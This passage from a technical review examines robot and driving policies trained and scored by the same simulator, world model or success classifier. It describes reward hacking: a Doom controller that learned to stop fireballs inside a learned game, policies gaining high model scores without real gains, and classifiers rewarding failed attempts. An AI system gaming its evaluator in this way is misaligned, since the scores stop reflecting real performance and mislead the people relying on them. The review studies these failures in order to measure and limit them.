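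More independent evidence comes from Huawei's commercial driving system, to which *World Engine* applied the same method. The base model had learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. The company's quality-assurance simulator runs the planner on the car's own computer, in scenes of about 20 seconds. After post-training, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5% across 643 difficult scenes, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8% in another set of 1,206. In 10,986 ordinary scenes, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% and with static ones by 20.0%, so the extra training on rare events didn't make everyday driving worse. The paper gives only percentages for these results, not collision counts, so it is hard to judge how much chance contributed.

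The post-trained model drove about 200 km on public roads in Shanghai without the safety driver having to take over. The base model needed one intervention, when another car began to merge into its lane. If the two models were equally safe and drove the same distance, there would be a 50% chance that a single intervention happened with the base model.

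## Manipulation policies trained in the simulator that tests them

Robot manipulation is the simplest case of using one test for both training and evaluation, because the reward and the published score often come from the same yes-or-no check. For example, a program checks during training whether a bowl is on a plate and gives the policy a reward of 1 or 0. After training, the same program runs again in the same simulator, and the share of 1s is reported as the success rate.

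Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack", and output movements of the arm and gripper. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, train it on large collections of robot data, then fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done correctly. OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA, contains LLaMA2-7B, the same language model that the RLPF motion generator contains.

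Many VLA papers report results on LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark that simulates a single robot arm in MuJoCo. It has four main suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies where an object is, Object varies which object to pick up, Goal varies what to do with the objects, and Long combines several steps. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations, and researchers usually test a policy 50 times on each task. Another suite, LIBERO-90, has 90 more tasks.

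### Reinforcement learning from task success

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) fine-tune OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations and then train it further with GRPO, the algorithm that trained the RLPF generator. The policy makes eight attempts from each starting scene. An attempt earns 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and every movement in the attempt gets that reward.

As with RLPF, GRPO learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the share of groups with mixed results is

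1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If a policy succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures is 99% when p is 0.5, 9% when p is 0.012, and zero when the policy never succeeds. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every attempt has the same result, and keep sampling until they have a full batch of mixed groups. They also make the policy's movements more random during training and let unlikely movements gain probability faster. The policy still needs some initial skill. On a task with two bottles, a policy that started at 1.2% success reached only 4.3%, while one that had learned from more demonstrations went from 29.7% to 68.3%.

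They also leave out the KL penalty. On LIBERO's long tasks, this slightly improved success and cut training time by about 10%. Without the penalty, no term in the objective keeps the policy close to the demonstrated way of doing a task.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
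| RoboTwin 1.0, four two-armed tasks | 39.8% | 70.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 12 two-armed tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Real robot, four two-armed tasks | 17.5% | 38.5% |

A policy trained on one demonstration per task and then with reinforcement learning scored higher on LIBERO than one trained on 50 demonstrations per task without reinforcement learning. This is a large practical benefit if demonstrations are hard to collect and simulation is easy to run.

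The LIBERO test closely resembles the training, though. For each suite, the policy practised in 500 simulated scenes, 50 per task. Li and colleagues describe the 50 test scenes per task as held out, but don't explain how they differ from the practice scenes. Even if no starting position appears in both sets, the instructions, objects, camera, physics and success check are the same. RoboTwin 2.0 is more varied, with random clutter, lighting, backgrounds and table heights, but like LIBERO it supplies both the training reward and the test score.

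Other groups now train VLAs similarly. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes online practice in simulation as an effective way to improve VLAs with fewer demonstrations. RLinf's *RL with LIBERO Benchmarks*, the documentation for an open-source training system, reports that a single OpenVLA-OFT policy went from 42.1% to 97.9% across all 130 LIBERO tasks.

### Pushing instead of grasping

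In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration shows it grasping the can, lifting it and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy often pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push in a task of placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behavior "pushcut" and present it as a discovery that imitation alone could not have produced.

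Whether pushing the can counts as evaluator exploitation depends on facts that the success check ignores. If the user only wants the can beside the pot, pushing is a good solution and may be quicker, but it would be a poor one if the can were open and full or if something stood in the way. Pushing also depends on how the can slides, so a policy could learn to rely on a simulated table that is smoother than a real one.

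Tests on a real robot could settle this last point, but Li and colleagues tried neither of the pushing tasks on hardware. The four tasks they did try were stacking bowls, picking up a bottle, ringing a bell, and one described in the text as handing over a block but in the results table as placing an empty cup. The policies, trained only in simulation, made 50 attempts at each task on a clean table with an unfamiliar background.

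Reinforcement learning raised the total from 35 successes in 200 attempts to 77, a difference far too large to be due to chance. For stacking bowls, where the simulated result is also available, success rose from 40.6% to 75.8% in simulation and from 38% to 70% on the robot. The real gain was therefore about 91% of the simulated gain. With 50 attempts per policy, the 95% interval for the real gain runs from roughly 14 to 50 percentage points, so the true proportion could be much lower. Still, this is good evidence that the policy learned something about stacking bowls and not just about the simulator. The bottle task and the disputed fourth task remained difficult, with successes rising from zero to seven out of 50 on the first and from one to five on the second.

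### Changing the scene in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

Two benchmarks from 2025 test how much a high LIBERO score depends on familiar scenes. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that a standard LIBERO test repeats the training task with only tiny changes in the objects' starting positions. They varied the objects' appearance, the starting positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. They then tested three VLAs that had learned from demonstrations: OpenVLA, and π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence.

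Moving the target object made most of the policies fail. OpenVLA's and π0's success rates dropped to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5's did at about 0.4 units. The arm often reached for the old location. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood. Replacing the instruction with a string of random letters hardly changed the movement. A policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove as separate tasks, but failed when one instruction combined them.

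In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more policies, including one trained by reinforcement learning. That policy, RIPT-VLA, is OpenVLA-OFT trained further with task success as the reward, much like SimpleVLA-RL. The table gives success rates for four of the policies, in percent.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
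| Nothing | 94.2 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 97.5 |
| Camera position | 15.8 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 58.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 36.7 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 87.9 |
| Background | 78.5 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 90.4 |
| Image noise | 79.4 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 73.8 |
| Object layout | 70.4 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 76.5 |

Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instruction has little effect because the policy relies mostly on the scene, not because it understands language well. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, so it must have been able to infer the task from the scene. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often reached for the original object.

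The wrist camera matters because it moves with the hand, so moving the other camera doesn't affect its view. The version of OpenVLA-OFT in SimpleVLA-RL has no wrist camera. Its 99.1% score on LIBERO may therefore be very sensitive to the other camera's position, though Li and colleagues didn't test that model on either of the new benchmarks.

### Memorised scenes or an exploited reward?

In these failures, a policy that learned only from demonstrations scored well because the test closely resembled its training data. The fault is in the test inputs, and more varied inputs expose it. This differs from evaluator exploitation because the policy never received the simulator's reward, so it had no opportunity to learn to exploit the success check. Developers may still introduce mild selection if they choose among checkpoints or designs based on LIBERO scores.

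Like other tests that change only the inputs, LIBERO-Plus can't expose a policy that exploits errors in the physics, because it still uses LIBERO's simulator. A high score would be good evidence only against memorisation.

RIPT-VLA provides the most direct evidence on how reinforcement learning affects memorisation. On all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks, it scored 68.4%, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. Reinforcement learning evidently didn't fix the fragility or make it much worse. But OpenVLA-OFT already scored 97.1% on LIBERO, so reinforcement learning had very little room to improve it. The result is weaker evidence about a policy like SimpleVLA-RL's one-demonstration version, whose score almost doubled with reinforcement learning.

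Li and colleagues also tested generalisation by training on nine tasks from a suite and testing on the tenth. They repeated this for three held-out tasks in each of three suites. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the held-out task all nine times, by as much as 36.5 points. Further imitation learning on demonstrations of the nine training tasks improved it once and often reduced it to zero.

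Both methods started with a model that had learned from one demonstration of every task in the suite, apparently including the reserved tasks, so these were not completely new. Without those demonstrations, the model never succeeded. On one bowl task, the starting model succeeded 43.3% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 71.8%. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning on related tasks can strengthen a weak skill, whereas further imitation tends to erase it. However, training and testing used the same physics and the same kind of success check.

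Broader training data can also reduce fragility. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

Newer policies are much more robust. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus after training only on standard LIBERO, and 82.3% after training on the LIBERO-Plus training set. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 86.2% for an adapted policy, with 77.5% on changed starting poses, and lists a competing policy at 88.0%. But memorisation has not disappeared. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) scored 97.4% on LIBERO and 72.7% on LIBERO-Plus without further training.

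*VLA-JEPA* (2026) classes LIBERO as a test on familiar scenes and LIBERO-Plus as a test on unfamiliar ones. The LIBERO-Plus scenes are unfamiliar only to policies that haven't trained on its variations. RLinf's *RL with LIBERO-Pro & LIBERO-Plus Benchmark* explains how to run reinforcement learning on both benchmarks, so a future score on either may again come from the same evaluator that supplied the training reward.

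### Training in the simulator to make it a better test

A little training in the test simulator makes the test more accurate for some general-purpose policies that learned from real robots. When one of these policies fails in simulation, it may lack the skill, or the simulated images may look too different from real ones.

SIMPLER, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to solve this problem. It pastes the background from real camera images behind the simulated robot. According to *POLARIS*, by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, SIMPLER was the first to show that simulation could evaluate manipulation policies from real robots, but its scores correlate poorly with the real performance of recent general-purpose policies. A fixed background also can't work with a moving wrist camera, which most of these policies now use.

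Policies can also do very badly in SIMPLER without adaptation. In *SITCOM* (2025), OpenVLA failed every attempt at two SIMPLER tasks and completed 4.2% of attempts at a third. *SITCOM* therefore fine-tuned a policy on 100 successful runs collected in the simulator. If such runs come from the test tasks, the policy learns the tasks as well as the look of the simulator, and a higher score could reflect either.

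POLARIS tries to teach only the look. It works as follows:

1. A user films a real scene for two to five minutes. Software reconstructs it as a cloud of small coloured discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting, which can produce realistic images from any angle, including the wrist camera's.
2. The software also extracts the shapes of surfaces, so that a physics simulator, Isaac Sim, can calculate contacts. A generative model turns photographs of objects into three-dimensional copies.
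3. People steer the simulated robot to collect about 350 demonstrations in 15 training scenes.
4. Each policy trains briefly on these demonstrations, for 1,000 steps. Only a tenth of each batch is simulated, and the rest comes from the policy's original data, so that it keeps its existing skills.
5. The adapted policy attempts tasks in six other scenes, which share no objects or surroundings with the 15 training scenes.

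Jain and colleagues then compared these results with the original policies' performance on a real robot. They used each adapted copy only to measure the original, and did not claim that the copy was an improvement.

Five policies attempted each task 50 times in simulation and 20 times in reality, with partial credit for steps such as reaching and lifting. The average Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.83, where 1 means the points fall on a rising straight line. Without the adaptation, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.98 with results from RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on real robots, but only four policies had results on both, so that figure could easily be too high.

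Several further tests support the visual explanation. Adding demonstrations from the test scenes produced about the same correlation as using the 15 separate scenes alone. If the benefit had come from learning the test tasks, the extra demonstrations should have raised it much more. Experiments that separated the effects of images and physics also suggested that the images were the main source of error. When Jain and colleagues randomly changed masses and friction by up to 20%, and controller settings by up to 10%, the correlation stayed at 0.76 or higher.

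LIBERO scores were also a poor guide to the same policies' real performance. After fine-tuning on LIBERO-90, nearly all of the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, but on the real robot they ranged from poor to very good. This comparison took roughly ten times as much compute as the one with POLARIS.

When Jain and colleagues continued the adaptation for up to 10,000 steps, the correlation fell, which they attribute to overfitting. POLARIS is also better at predicting how policies rank than at predicting their actual success rates, and one of the five policies did much worse in simulation than its real performance would suggest.

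### Rank correlation with five policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators (SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM) with a real arm. It uses nine matched tasks and five policies, and changes the visuals, layout, instructions or objects. The study includes 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones.

Its main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the policies. If d is the difference between a policy's rank in simulation and its rank on the real robot, and n is the number of policies,

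ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With five policies, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/20, which ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. The table shows each policy's rank in REALM with changed visuals next to its real-world rank. The two GR00T policies come from NVIDIA.

| Policy | Rank on the real robot | Rank in REALM | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| π0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
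| π0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| π0-FAST | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. Despite this positive correlation, the simulator ranked the wrong policy first and put the worst policy in the middle. Ranking five policies at random would also give a correlation of 0.6 or more about 17.5% of the time. The real ranks are uncertain too, because each depends on about 45 attempts. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the success rate is about 7 percentage points.

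Averaged over the types of change, the rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. Fine-tuning the policies on a few demonstrations in REALM raised its average from 0.700 to 0.875. This corresponds to a fall from 24 to 10 in the sum of squared rank differences across the four rankings. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking adds 2 to this sum, so the improvement is equivalent to undoing seven such swaps.

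The fine-tuned policies' failures in simulation were also more like those on the real robot, where unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble and changed layouts the next most. *A Practical Recipe* scores how badly each type of change affects a policy, from 0 for the least harmful to 1 for the most. Fine-tuning reduced the average difference between the simulated and real scores from 0.110 to 0.041. Some policies nevertheless had lower success rates after fine-tuning, for example at stacking a cube, so the method can make a simulator more informative without raising the success rates measured in it.

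Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies were still ranked reasonably accurately, but the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. *A Practical Recipe* suggests that the policies had overfitted to single tasks and become less sensitive to changes such as a reworded instruction. If so, too much fine-tuning recreates the problem that LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus found in policies trained on LIBERO.

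The demonstrations in this study, unlike those in POLARIS, came from the tasks it tested. The different amounts of data were all judged by agreement with the same real results, so the best setting's 0.875 is probably a little too high, just as the top score among several policies tends to be. A new set of policies or tasks would give a fairer estimate.

### Rankings and policies trained on the score

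The policies in both correlation studies learned by imitation. None had been trained with the simulator's success check as a reward, so a high correlation for these policies may not hold for policies that were.

Suppose five policies succeed 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, both in simulation and on a real robot, so the rank correlation is 1. A developer then trains the 40% policy in the simulator until it succeeds 90% of the time there, but it reaches only 45% on the real robot. The simulator now ranks it first, although it ranks fourth on the real robot. The squared rank differences add up to 12, and the correlation drops to 0.4. The simulator hasn't changed, and the correlation of 1 was correct for the original policies.

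PDMS has the same problem in driving. It ranked finished planners well but could still mislead when used as a reward. The fine-tuning in POLARIS carries less of this risk because it copies demonstrations, gives every policy the same short training, and never rewards success in the test scenes. Some risk remains, because the loss of correlation after longer training shows that imitation can distort the test too.

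A correlation study could cover optimised policies by testing each one before and after reinforcement learning and comparing its gain in simulation with its gain on the robot. SimpleVLA-RL's bowl-stacking result is one such comparison. The tasks in which the policy learned to push would provide a more demanding comparison, because reinforcement learning changed how the robot did the task as well as how often it succeeded.

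## Learned world models as both training environment and test

LIBERO and RoboTwin use equations written by people to calculate how objects move. A world model learns to predict this from recordings. It usually takes the current camera images and the robot's next actions, and generates the video that the cameras would record next. Developers can simulate a towel or a bag of bread this way without modelling it by hand. However, the physics is encoded in a neural network, so nobody can inspect it for mistakes.

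### How a world model scores a policy

A typical test works as follows:

1. A real camera image and an instruction set the scene.
2. The policy chooses a short run of actions, such as the next eight.
3. The world model generates the images that should follow.
4. The policy receives the latest of these images and chooses its next actions.
5. When the attempt ends, a judge decides from the video whether the robot completed the task. The judge can be a person, a small classifier or a general vision-language model.

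Running a policy many times in a world model gives a success rate. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) evaluates a world model mainly by how well these simulated success rates agree with real-world ones across policies.

Some evaluations don't show the world model's generated images to the policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gave its world model the first image and the full sequence of actions from each of 540 robot runs, 90 for each of six policies. With GPT-5 as the judge, predicted and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.983. However, the policies had chosen those actions while seeing real images, so the test doesn't show how they would respond to the world model's mistakes.

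A policy can be wrongly scored as successful in two ways. The world model may generate a false event, such as a cup rising with the gripper although the fingers missed it, and the judge then correctly reports what the video shows. Or the video may be accurate and the judge may misread it, for instance by taking a bowl behind a plate to be on the plate. Running the same actions on a robot checks the video, and showing the judge real footage with known outcomes checks the judge. Training can exploit either error. In *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026), the video generator itself was being trained, and some of its videos received high scores without showing a completed task.

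### Ha and Schmidhuber's learned game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) demonstrated the problem with a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. They recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next image's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely inside the game as predicted by the second network.

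In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish in mid-air. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could read the predictor's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed the problem by adding randomness. Their predictor gives a range of possible next states, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each one in 100 real games.

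| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the controller did. The controller trained there got a nearly perfect score in the learned game but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210. Raising the temperature added randomness, which brought the fireballs back and made any particular exploit less reliable. At 1.15 the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller trained there did best in the real game. At 1.30 the extra difficulty began to interfere with learning.

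The rank correlation between scores in the learned game and scores in the real game is −0.7, and the controller with the highest training score was the worst in the real game. Each controller trained at a different temperature, so the training scores don't come from a single test. Still, they couldn't be used to identify 1.15 as the best temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber identified it by testing the controllers in the real game, which is easier with Doom than with a robot.

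### World models as tests of finished policies

Recent evaluators are far more realistic. *WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted a large video model to a two-armed robot, used it to test four policies on five tasks with Gemini 2.0 as the judge, and compared the results with more than 1,000 real trials. On three of the tasks, it also tried a conventional simulator, RoboTwin, with its images altered to look more realistic. The average Pearson correlation with real success was 0.942 for the world model and 0.411 for RoboTwin.

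Each of these correlations is calculated from only four policies. If the policies' scores were normally distributed and unrelated to their real success, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely, and a correlation of at least 0.887, the lowest of the three task results, would occur about 6% of the time. The agreement across all three tasks is more convincing than any single correlation.

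The generated videos were worst for weak policies. Objects changed shape, appeared or vanished, and the robot's arms left ghost images. Li and colleagues suspect the model had seen too few failed attempts. When one policy raised both arms straight up, a dangerous movement, the video collapsed into a mosaic. The researchers propose using this kind of collapse as a safety warning, though it may only show that the input was unfamiliar.

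*WorldEval* also depends on the policies it tests, because its video model takes activations from inside the policy network as input rather than the robot's actions. The model learned to interpret these activations from the final version of each policy, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier versions produce different activations and so poorer videos. Further training would change the activations too, so a policy could get a different score without behaving differently.

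In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict four camera views at once. They tested eight policy checkpoints on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran over 1,600 real trials. People judged the videos, which avoided errors from an automatic judge. The model ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. When the team changed the background or objects, the correlation between predicted and real success rates for their best policy was 0.86 across the kinds of change.

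This model has trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Each attempt lasted only eight seconds. The team also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. It predicted that a robot told to grab a block quickly would touch a person's hand, and that another would close a laptop on a pair of scissors. Each robot did what the model had predicted when the team staged the scenes with props.

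Many other world models overestimate success instead, particularly for weak policies. *GroundedDream* (2026) found this in two models and notes that it makes good and bad policies look more alike. *DreamTrue* (2026) fitted a line to the scores from baseline world models on three two-armed tasks:

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

The error hardly matters for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, which would score about 91%. But a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would score about 18%, so at least 44% of its apparent successes would be false. This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, which often starts with a weak policy and would reward those false successes. *DreamTrue*'s own model had almost no such bias, and its average error was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline.

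A world model can also get success rates roughly right but be wrong about why policies fail. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), the world model that best matched five policies' success rates had a correlation of 0.60 for success but only 0.35 for failures of execution.

The policies in the *WorldEval* and Veo studies learned from human demonstrations, and none trained inside the world model that tested it. As with conventional simulators, the high correlations may therefore not hold for policies trained on the score. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also points out this limit.

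### Reinforcement learning inside the model

*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model to train OpenVLA-OFT, the same VLA that SimpleVLA-RL trains in a conventional simulator. The policy first makes 128 or 1,280 attempts in the real environment. Recordings of these attempts adapt the world model to the policy's behaviour, including its failures, which demonstrations rarely show. The policy then practises only in video generated by the world model, making several attempts from each starting image, and GRPO compares their results.

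The reward comes from a classifier that takes an eight-frame window of video at a time. It was trained on real recordings, with the ends of successful attempts as positive examples. If any window looks enough like a success, the whole attempt gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0.

Zhu and colleagues report that the classifier had an F1 score, which reflects both missed successes and false alarms, above 0.95 on every task, and they say this effectively mitigates reward hacking. But a classifier that is accurate on ordinary attempts may be less accurate on attempts by a policy that has trained against it. GRPO also gives rare successes a large advantage, so when the classifier passes a failed attempt by mistake, training strongly reinforces that attempt.

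The method nevertheless improved performance outside the world model. On four tasks in MimicGen, a physics simulator that stands in for the real environment, average success rose from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 attempts and to 57.6% with 1,280. GRPO applied directly in MimicGen reached 33.2% and 37.1% with the same numbers of attempts. On a physical robot that had to fit a square over a peg with 5 mm of clearance, success rose from 53% to 70%, but with 30 trials per policy, chance could explain the difference. These comparisons don't include success inside the world model, so readers can't calculate the gain transfer.

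In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do compare success in the world model with success in an independent evaluator. They train the same VLA in a different video model, with a classifier that judges single images. The independent evaluator here is LIBERO, which has different physics and a different success check. As training went on, success in the world model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. They show this gap only as curves and give no numbers for it.

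Their follow-up, *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tests how much the world model's quality matters. It changes only the training environment, keeping the starting policy, reward classifier and training settings the same. The table gives success in RoboTwin from 256 random starting states.

| Where the policy practised | Adjust a bottle | Click a bell |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.7% | 72.7% |
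| Ctrl-World | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| WoVR, adapted to three cameras | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| WoVR+ | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| RoboTwin, same number of attempts as the world models used | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| RoboTwin, no limit on attempts | 94.5% | 98.8% |

Practice in WoVR+ gave 81% to 89% of the improvement available from unlimited practice in RoboTwin itself. Practice in Ctrl-World, one of the two models that *GroundedDream* found too optimistic, gave about a quarter of that improvement or less on both tasks.

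Policies from both projects also improved on real robots. With WoVR, average success on three tasks rose from 51% to 80% on a Franka arm and from 16% to 29% on a less precise AgileX arm, with 90 trials per policy on each arm. With WoVR+, average success rose from 39% to 56% over six tasks and 120 trials. These gains show that the policies learned something useful, even if the world models overestimated how much.

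### Limiting how far the model can mislead

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true environment ranks them the other way round. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Under a looser definition, it derives a "safe horizon", a prediction length within which a developer can avoid exploitation.

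Short predictions help because errors accumulate as each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. WoVR therefore starts some attempts from a recorded image close to the point where the policy usually fails. On two LIBERO suites, average success was 82.5% with these starts and 79.7% without them.

WMPO instead generates complete attempts, because a short clip that ends before the outcome is hard to reward. Longer videos give the world model more chances to make errors, but shorter ones rely on a judge to recognise partial progress, which it may get wrong.

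WoVR+ divides long tasks into stages, each with its own starting images and success classifier. Its hardest task, packing a phone into a box, has four stages and takes about 700 control steps. When the world model generated the whole task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated how often the robot completed the later stages. Starting each stage from recorded images gave estimates much closer to reality.

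| Training for phone packing | Real successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6 |
| Whole task, one reward at the end | 10 |
| Whole task, a reward for each stage | 11 |
| Separate stages, practised as often as the policy reached them | 4 |
| Separate stages, practised equally often | 15 |

Both versions with separate stages used the same short predictions, yet one did worse than training on demonstrations alone. The weaker one completed the final stage in four of the 18 trials that reached it, and the other in 15 of 16. Short predictions can make the training signal more accurate, but the policy still needs enough practice at each stage.

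Developers can also restrict what the policy tries. Reinforcement learning adds random variation to the robot's actions. If each action in a sequence varies independently, the arm jitters in ways that are rare in the world model's training data. WoVR+ instead shifts the whole sequence in the same direction. After 50 updates, this gave 91.8% success on the bottle task, compared with 74.2% for independent variation.

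Uncertainty penalties take a more direct approach. A developer can train several world models, called an ensemble, and reduce the reward when their predictions disagree:

adjusted reward = reward − λ · disagreement

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages the policy from entering situations the models know little about. It can't catch an error that all of them share, which is likely if they learned from the same recordings. Ha and Schmidhuber likewise wrote that uncertainty estimates help but don't fully solve the problem. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, adds that checking whether generated experience is reliable enough to use doesn't by itself establish a real gain.

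Neither WMPO nor WoVR lists an ensemble among its main remedies, and the evidence from other systems is limited. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards on a simple swinging task, but attributes this to short predictions and constant replanning. It suggests ensembles only as a further step. *HaWMPO* (2026) tries to keep false video from misleading the policy. When every world model was trained once and then fixed, it averaged 63.7% on three LIBERO suites, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR and 48.7% for the starting policy.

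### Refreshing the model with the policy's own data

As a policy changes, it encounters situations that were rare in the world model's training data. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop of running the new policy in the real environment, retraining the world model on the results, and training the policy further. *VLAW* (2026) also alternates between improving the policy and improving the world model.

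WoVR provides the most useful measurements because it separates the effect of newer data from the effect of more data. Its first world model learns from 1,500 attempts by the starting policy. After some training, the improved policy makes 1,000 more attempts, which refresh the model. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained another world model on 2,500 attempts, all by the starting policy. The table gives success in LIBERO for policies that began with one demonstration per task.

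| Data for the world model | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| 1,500 attempts by the starting policy | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the starting policy | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy, 1,000 by the improved one | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

With the same amount of data, refreshing the world model added five points. If each suite had the usual 500 test episodes, chance alone would not normally produce a gain that large, though differences between training runs could explain part of it. Most of the improvement, 27.5 of the 32.5 points, came without a refresh. WoVR+ also achieved its real-robot gains on six tasks using a world model that received no new data during training.

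After the refresh, success in WoVR's world model moved closer to success in LIBERO, so the new data corrected some of the errors the policy had encountered. The score could still become less accurate again, because the policy keeps training in the refreshed model and can find new errors there.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of attempts in the model and 50% on the robot. The developers add recordings of its robot attempts to the model's training data, and the refreshed model scores it at 52%. Further training in the model raises that score to 85%, but real success rises only to 58%. The refreshed model was accurate for the policy that supplied the data, but the gap has grown back to 27 points because each round of training creates its own simulation optimisation bias. WoVR's curves cover a single refresh, so they can't show whether the gap shrinks over repeated rounds or keeps coming back.

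The refresh also corrects only part of the evaluator, since Jiang and colleagues describe retraining the world model but not the success classifier. If the policy has learned to produce images that the classifier wrongly labels as successes, a more accurate world model will reproduce those images more faithfully, and they will still earn the reward.

The kind of new data may also matter. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) compared two sets of failures for training a world model in LIBERO, keeping everything else in training the same. One set was 140 fresh failures by a policy. The other was 140 counterfactual failures, which repeat the actions of a successful attempt up to some point and then change them so that the attempt fails. The difference between the values the model gave to successes and failures rose from 0.002 to 0.014 with the policy's failures, and from 0.002 to 0.124 with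 the counterfactual ones.

This suggests that a model can be trained on many failures without learning which actions caused them. But the test cases were also counterfactual, which favours the version trained on similar examples. The paper cautions that the two sets differ in the type and timing of failures, and that the result doesn't establish that policy failures are ineffective in general.

None of these reinforcement-learning experiments trained a policy in one world model and scored it in another that had learned from different recordings. Such a test could help show how much of a rise in score depends on the first model's errors. The studies' tests in physics simulators and on robots show whether a policy really improved, but not whether a world model can still rank policies trained inside it. WoVR+ comes closest to testing this. It compared success in the model and on the robot for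 two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 attempts in each setting, and found a correlation of 0.97. However, none of those policies had yet been trained with reinforcement learning, and the correlation pools easy and hard tasks, so differences between tasks could account for much of it.

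## Keeping a test independent of training

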